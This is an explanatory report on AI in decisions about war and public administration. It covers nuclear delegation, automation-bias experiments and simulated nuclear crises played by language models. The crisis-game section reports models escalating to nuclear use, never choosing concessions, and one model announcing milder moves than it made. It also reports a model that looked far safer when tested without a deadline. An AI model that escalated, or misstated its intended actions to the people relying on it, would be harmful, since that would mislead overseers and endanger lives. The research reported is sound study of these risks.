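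Diplomats continued to discuss the subject at talks in Geneva in 2026, where many participants stressed that people must make decisions about nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. In November Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said that his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from making decisions about weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). But the wider negotiations on nuclear weapons are going badly. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

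Rivals cannot verify that any of these governments keeps people in control. Inspectors would have to examine some of a state's most secret equipment to find out whether software can send a launch order, and what they learned might help an enemy disable it. Resolution 80/23 calls only for voluntary information sharing and exempts anything that would harm national security. Governments could more easily show that they have safeguards such as independent warning sensors, or exchange accounts of past false alarms, but neither would prove who makes the final decision.

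### Automated defences that could start a war

A nuclear launch has a clear moment of decision, but a state might enter a conventional war because a machine with authority over one small act of defence took a step that its leaders could not undo. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that states may come to see autonomous systems as necessary against hypersonic missiles and other attacks too fast for people to handle. Letting such a system start using force may in effect delegate the decision to go to war.

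This could happen in cyber defence. Suppose software detects an attack on a country's electricity grid and automatically disables the computers it appears to come from. If the attacker routed it through a hospital in another country, the software would attack the hospital's computers. Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, claimed in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a programme that could strike back in this way, and warned that it could make this mistake.

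Missile defence raises the problem when a system fires at the launcher as well as the incoming missile, because it has then struck another country, perhaps before the prime minister knows that anything has happened. A system that only destroys incoming missiles over its own territory leaves the government free to decide what to do next.

Ground robots could cause a similar clash. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) opens with a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian patrols, each with an armed robot, meet on their border. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle, and the Russian robot records the shots. If the robots then fired at each other, both governments would learn of the battle only after it had killed soldiers, when backing down would be harder.

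Many countries already use automatic air defences, and no war is known to have begun because of them. A system that could strike back across a border would carry a greater risk of starting one.

The law is also unclear. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, although presidents claim the authority to repel sudden attacks. If a president approves a defence system in January and it fires on another country in June, it is debatable whether he decided to use force in June, or decided to at all. Deeks thinks any state considering such a system should first assess whether its law allows its leader to delegate the decision. She also wants Congress to write strong oversight into law, according to UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*. Congress could not review a response that takes seconds, but it could examine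 the rules beforehand, such as whether the system may fire beyond the country's borders.

### AI advice on whether to fight

Leaders could also ask AI for advice on whether to go to war but make the decision themselves. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) points out that machine learning can predict likely outcomes, compare the risks of different choices and find patterns that human analysts would miss. Leaders would want all three abilities when deciding whether to use force.

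Erskine and Miller, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, consider it inevitable that AI will enter these decisions, and expect it soon. They give two reasons: AI is already spreading through other kinds of decision, and states feel a need to match their potential adversaries. They discuss four complications:

- AI may displace human judgment, which could undermine deterrence or cause unintended escalation.
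- Automation bias may lead officials to accept its output and let their own expertise decline.
- Leaders may be unable to explain an opaque recommendation, which could weaken the legitimacy of a war at home and abroad.
- AI may disrupt the organisations and chains of command through which governments decide.

Suppose a system estimates an 80% chance that a neighbour will invade within two days. The prime minister cannot find out why the figure is so high, and her generals, who have used the system for years, no longer make their own estimates. She mobilises the army as a precaution. The neighbour's system detects the mobilisation and raises its estimate of an attack, giving its government a reason to mobilise too. Together, the two systems have brought the countries closer to war, although neither has any formal authority.

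Erskine and Miller's forecast is much more convincing for AI that advises leaders than for AI with full authority to decide. Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyse information that reaches leaders, who give up no power by reading it. Decades of nuclear rivalry have not led governments to delegate the decision to launch, which is evidence that such delegation is not inevitable.

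Johnson (2020), in *Dr. Strangelove Redux?*, doubts that keeping AI in an advisory role would make it safe, because he thinks decision-support tools could replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. Empathy mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba and looked for a way to let the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw without humiliation. Johnson also asks how terrorists or states without nuclear weapons might use AI to put pressure on nuclear states. One way might be to feed false information into a crisis.

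People misjudge their enemies too. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they wrongly believed it had weapons of mass destruction, and an AI adviser that reported its uncertainty accurately might have helped. Johnson's objection is strongest if leaders treat AI as a cure for human error and stop looking for other opinions. Researchers have begun to study how AI models behave in simulated crises, but no country was at risk in those simulations.

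### Why people have kept the launch decision

Leaders may have shown this restraint because they want to keep power. A president who hands the launch decision to a machine can no longer use that decision to bargain, and may be unable to call off an attack. This fits the Soviet leaders' decision to keep control of the switch for Perimeter. But the desire to keep power can also be a reason to automate. Eisenhower shared his authority so that an enemy could not eliminate it by killing him, and a dictator who fears assassination might announce automatic retaliation to protect himself. North Korea's law combines automatic retaliation with a strict rule that its leader commands the nuclear forces.

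Submarines offer a better explanation. An enemy cannot easily find them, so a state that keeps some at sea can still retaliate after losing every missile on land. With this *secure second strike*, the state gains little from answering within minutes. In the two-state game, suppose that a state that holds back while its rival delegates loses only 0.5 instead of 4, and that delegating alone gains nothing because the rival's submarines would survive. Neither state would then delegate if its expected loss from a failure, *c*, was above 0.5. A failure could start a nuclear war, so *c* could exceed 0.5 even if the chance of such a war were very small.

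Differences between countries broadly support this explanation. The United States, Britain and France rely heavily on submarines, and none is known to have built a dead hand. The Soviet Union, which kept most of its warheads on land, built Perimeter. North Korea, which has a small arsenal and fears an attack on its leadership, passed its law on automatic strikes. These are only a few cases, and the countries differ in many other ways, including how much their leaders trust their officers.

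Distrust of machines probably also played a part, and the false alarms gave both sides good reason for it. But a dead hand does not require AI. Soviet engineers in the 1980s could build sensors and a radio link, which were enough for a crude automatic system, and the leadership apparently decided against one. Leaders may have worried more about the consequences of a mistake than about how often mistakes would happen.

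Better AI would remove only part of this distrust. Goldfarb and Lindsay noted the shortage of reliable data, and *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) also points out that AI needs many opportunities for training, which wars are too rare and unpredictable to provide. Engineers can use data from decades of test launches to train a system to recognise missiles, but nobody has data on how a nuclear war between two armed states begins. In *In the AI age, the world must work together*, Johnson (2021) thought that people greatly overestimated what military AI could do, particularly in the nuclear field. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the gap between what people expect and what it can do is probably smaller now.

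The explanations matter because they could stop applying at different times. Leaders will presumably go on wanting power, but AI may weaken the other two reasons together. Software that makes a warning system more reliable could also help an enemy find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors. Experts disagree about whether this will ever work well enough to threaten a whole fleet. If it did, leaders would have less time to decide and, at the same time, more reason to trust the machine.

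## Experiments on deference to AI and on AI in crisis games

A promise to keep people in control of a decision is useful only if they notice when the machine is wrong. We can rarely tell from real cases how often they do, because we don't know what an Israeli officer or a Dutch caseworker would have decided without the software. Researchers can estimate this better by giving similar people different advice, or by studying what staff did when a system displayed the wrong result. Other researchers have let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make countries' decisions in simulated crises without any human involvement.

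### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. The test worked like this:

1. Participants practised on five clear images and learned each time whether they were right.
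2. They then saw ten images with some or all of the aircraft's features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to answer.
3. After most answers, a "team member" made a suggestion. This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the description said that it had finished extensive testing and training or was still going through them.
4. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

The suggestions were right or wrong at random, and participants changed their answers 23% of the time. That figure understates how often they deferred when a suggestion contradicted them, because a suggestion that agreed with someone's first answer gave them no reason to change it. If right and wrong suggestions were equally common, half of them would have contradicted the participant, however skilled the participant was. Participants would then have changed their answers in almost half of the disagreements.

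Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to its answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a moderate amount, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails.

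The most experienced participants also seem to have used the advice better. Among people who had done badly in practice and knew little about AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those who knew the most, nearly 70% corrected a wrong answer.

This is weak evidence that sending army officers on an AI course would make them more careful. Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who already know a lot about it may be more careful for other reasons. The sample also included few real experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got full marks on both questions about AI. A short course might even move officers from the cautious beginning of the curve to the overconfident middle.

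Participants switched more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser had finished its training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised their rate of switching by only 1.7 percentage points on average, though the effect was larger among people who already trusted AI.

The participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for the junior staff who identify aircraft, because few people in the armed forces have long experience of AI. However, an air defence crew trains for its task and can ask another unit what it sees. Training does not always help. Crews of Patriot missile batteries habitually left the system on its automatic settings, and in 2003 failures in its automated tracking and identification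 systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study experienced staff making real decisions. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that searched the family's official records and displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflected the chance that officials would remove a child from the home or that someone would report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

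For some time, the tool wrongly read certain facts about families as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

| Type of call | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All calls, before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Calls that the tool labelled mandatory | 66% |
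| Calls that it labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The tool influenced the workers, but they did not always follow it. Before it arrived, they had investigated 58% of the calls that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls that it had wrongly labelled mandatory, even though this meant going to a supervisor.

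The workers were much better at noticing danger the tool had missed than false alarms. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated about twice as often as they did for other calls with the same score. The investigators who visited these families often agreed with them, opening a case for more than half, compared with 15% of the others. But when the displayed score was too high, workers were noticeably more sceptical only at the top of the scale. They still investigated families with a mistaken mandatory label more often than the average family.

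The difference matters for Robodebt and MiDAS because both systems produced false alarms that wrongly accused people. A child-welfare worker who misses an abused child may regret it for life, so she has a strong reason to doubt a reassuring score. An official in a fraud department that has promised savings has less reason to doubt an accusation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. They heard the call themselves, and they had the time and access to look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, workers will catch fewer of the tool's errors as experienced staff retire.

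The study has some weaknesses. The researchers judged the workers against the tool's own corrected score, which is only an estimate of the danger to a child. Many of the errors were small, so some wrongly flagged families were probably close to the threshold and worth a visit. The county also investigates about as many calls as its resources allow, so staff may have declined some flagged calls because they had no one to send, though that would not explain why they declined wrongly flagged calls more often.

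### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials who question a machine's advice can still be unfair if they question it more for some people than for others. In a series of experiments in the Netherlands, participants evaluated teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

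This habit, called *selective adherence*, could make a biased system worse, because reviewers would correct its mistakes about people they like but accept those about people they distrust. It could also make a fair system biased. If software wrongly accuses 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers correct 50 of the mistakes in the first group but only 20 in the second, the first group is left with 50 false accusations and the second with 80.

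The researchers later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade as people forget the scandal. The civil servants may also have guessed what the experiment was about.

Evidence on whether race affects how people use algorithmic advice is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode ratings of low or moderate risk more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, however, child welfare workers did not seem to follow their screening tool more readily for one race than for another, and investigation rates fell slightly for black children and rose slightly for white ones.

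Another study they cite looked at Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences. The child-welfare workers had instead leaned towards intervening. Both groups seem to have corrected mainly the mistakes that worried them most. A government therefore needs to know which mistakes its reviewers worry about before it relies on them to protect people.

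### Why the results differ

The participants in the aircraft test had a few seconds to check the suggestion against only a partly hidden image, while the child-welfare workers had a caller, a file and their own experience. We would expect the aircraft participants to defer more. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on machines, and that being answerable to others reduces it.

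The type of question probably matters too. Some questions already have an answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, and someone who can't see the aircraft clearly may assume that a machine can. Others require a forecast that nobody can be certain of, such as what will happen to a child next year. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from the first kind, such as reading cockpit instruments or diagnosing patients. Most evidence of the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment, comes from forecasting. Target identification is closer to the first kind, while deciding whether a neighbour is about to invade is closer to forecasting.

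How often people receive advice also affects how they respond to it. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people who received algorithmic advice all the time responded weakly to it and often failed to recognise when it would help them. People who received it only when it was likely to improve on their own prediction responded to it more and made more accurate predictions. An official who sees a recommendation on every file may therefore start to ignore the recommendations, even when they are right.

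In the same experiment, people began to imitate the algorithm after repeated exposure. This could undermine a human check in a way that is hard to see, because a caseworker who has absorbed the software's habits might judge every file herself and still repeat its mistakes.

Deference may also depend on whether people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Participants in the aircraft test answered first, so they had an opinion to defend. In many offices, officials see the software's draft first and may never form a separate opinion, so they could defer more than the participants did.

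All these systems gave a score, a prediction or a short suggestion. A language model can also give reasons and answer objections. This might help a reviewer find a mistake, or it might convince her that there isn't one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

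### Language models as leaders of nuclear states

Researchers have also studied what AI systems do when they make decisions without a person. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues gave a crisis scenario involving the United States and China to language models and national security experts, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

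Payne, of King's College London, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear superpower in a territorial crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, which made 21 games. In every turn, a model had to:

1. assess the situation and its opponent;
2. predict the opponent's next move;
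3. announce what it intended to do;
4. choose what it would actually do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Both sides moved at the same time. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a disobedient officer. Only that model was told that the move was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The table shows how far each model escalated in its 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two.

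| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, through the accident rule |

Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Models tried to calm a crisis only by using less force. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear moves.

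GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of six appearances, and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used these weapons every time and won six of its eight games. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned them into an all-out nuclear war. A president reading that description might have been reassured, because it didn't mention that the order could go wrong.

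The models' forecasts were often good, but they could fail when a mistake mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left and concluded from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened all-out nuclear attack and won. A government would find this kind of failure hard to guard against, because after an adviser had been right about a rival for months, the government would trust it enough to act on a wrong forecast.

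The models also misled each other. Claude's low-level moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level moves were more aggressive than it had announced. This suggests that a country could not safely rely on a rival AI system's announcements. Claude was deceiving an opponent, as human leaders do, so the games don't show that a model would deceive the government it worked for.

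### How much the nuclear games prove

The design of the games probably raised the 95% figure. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use high by historical standards, and no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But people who know they are in a game may use nuclear weapons more freely than a real president would. Payne's games had no human players, so we can't tell how much of the difference from history comes from the models. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts was better designed to answer that question, though it used older models.

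The instructions also encouraged aggression. They described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios presented an opportunity as one that might not come again. Claude cited that instruction as a reason to press its advantage. A model that escalates in a role that calls for boldness may simply be following instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because a real leader could also tell an adviser to be bold.

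The deadlines were also a problem because defeat on the last turn was final, so a losing side had little to gain from restraint. A real government that loses a province still has to live with the consequences of a nuclear strike. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A better test would run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

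All-out war, the most alarming result, occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The accident rule produced the other two cases. The sample was also only 21 games, so one different result would change the rate of nuclear use by almost five percentage points.

Nuclear weapons went unused in only one game, in which GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats and alerts. Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario, so the choice of model would affect the risk of escalation if a government gave AI authority in a crisis. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from training that rewards models for harmless answers, but could not confirm this from outside the company. If that is the cause, a supplier could change how a country's AI behaves in a crisis through an ordinary update.

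Rivalry could lead governments to choose the wrong model. A defence ministry that ran games like Payne's and bought the model that won most often would have bought Claude, which won two thirds of its games against the other models, partly because it escalated more readily. The cautious version of GPT-5.2 would have come last, although a country that wants to avoid nuclear war might prefer it. The ministry could avoid choosing the wrong model by counting a war as a loss for both sides.

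Governments may have a more direct incentive to give machines authority. Payne cites survey experiments published by Schwartz and Horowitz in 2025, which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because they leave people less control. This is the argument for a "dead hand". But the surveys measured how people judge threats, while opponents in Payne's games usually responded to nuclear moves without backing down. If a government automated its threat to frighten a rival, the rival might have automated its own threat too.

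### When a human check reduces mistakes

A reviewer can make a system's results worse as well as better, because she may overturn correct decisions. Suppose she catches 40% of the system's mistakes and overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions as the system improves.

| Mistakes by the system | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she overturns | Mistakes left |
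|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

The same reviewer cuts the mistakes of a poor system by 22% and more than doubles those of a good one. In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer overturns a share *k* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its right ones, she reduces the number of mistakes only when

e × k > (1 − e) × f

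She must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one when *e* is 10%, and more than 99 times as likely when *e* is 1%. A ministry that wanted to remove its reviewers could use this arithmetic to argue that they were doing harm, and the argument will become more convincing as AI improves.

However, it counts every mistake equally. If the decisions are air strikes, the reviewer in the last row prevents four wrong strikes and blocks 20 justified ones. The check may be well worth keeping, because a commander can usually reconsider a building the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on a school. It is harder to justify if the 20 blocked targets include a missile launcher that is about to fire. In decisions about benefits, overturning a correct finding of fraud costs the government some money, while leaving a false one in place can make a family lose its home.

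The experiments suggest that a reviewer is most likely to catch mistakes if she has evidence unfiltered by the system, enough time to examine it, and practice making such decisions herself. Governments that delegate to save money or time have a reason to cut all three, even if a person must still approve each decision.

A government could measure how much protection human review still provides. A benefits office could put 50 files with known errors into its reviewers' normal queue each month and count how many they catch. If they caught only five, ministers would know that the review was nominal before a scandal revealed it. The office could also have staff decide some cases before seeing the software's recommendation, to check whether they still reach their own conclusions.

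Deference to AI in a crisis would be much harder to test. Participants in the aircraft test were somewhat more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a game had a deadline. A leader with only minutes to decide might therefore rely most on an AI adviser just when its advice was most dangerous. The experiments were separate, so neither tested this combination. To test it, a government would have to put its own officials and the model they use through the same simulated crisis, with a deadline and some deliberately wrong advice from the model.
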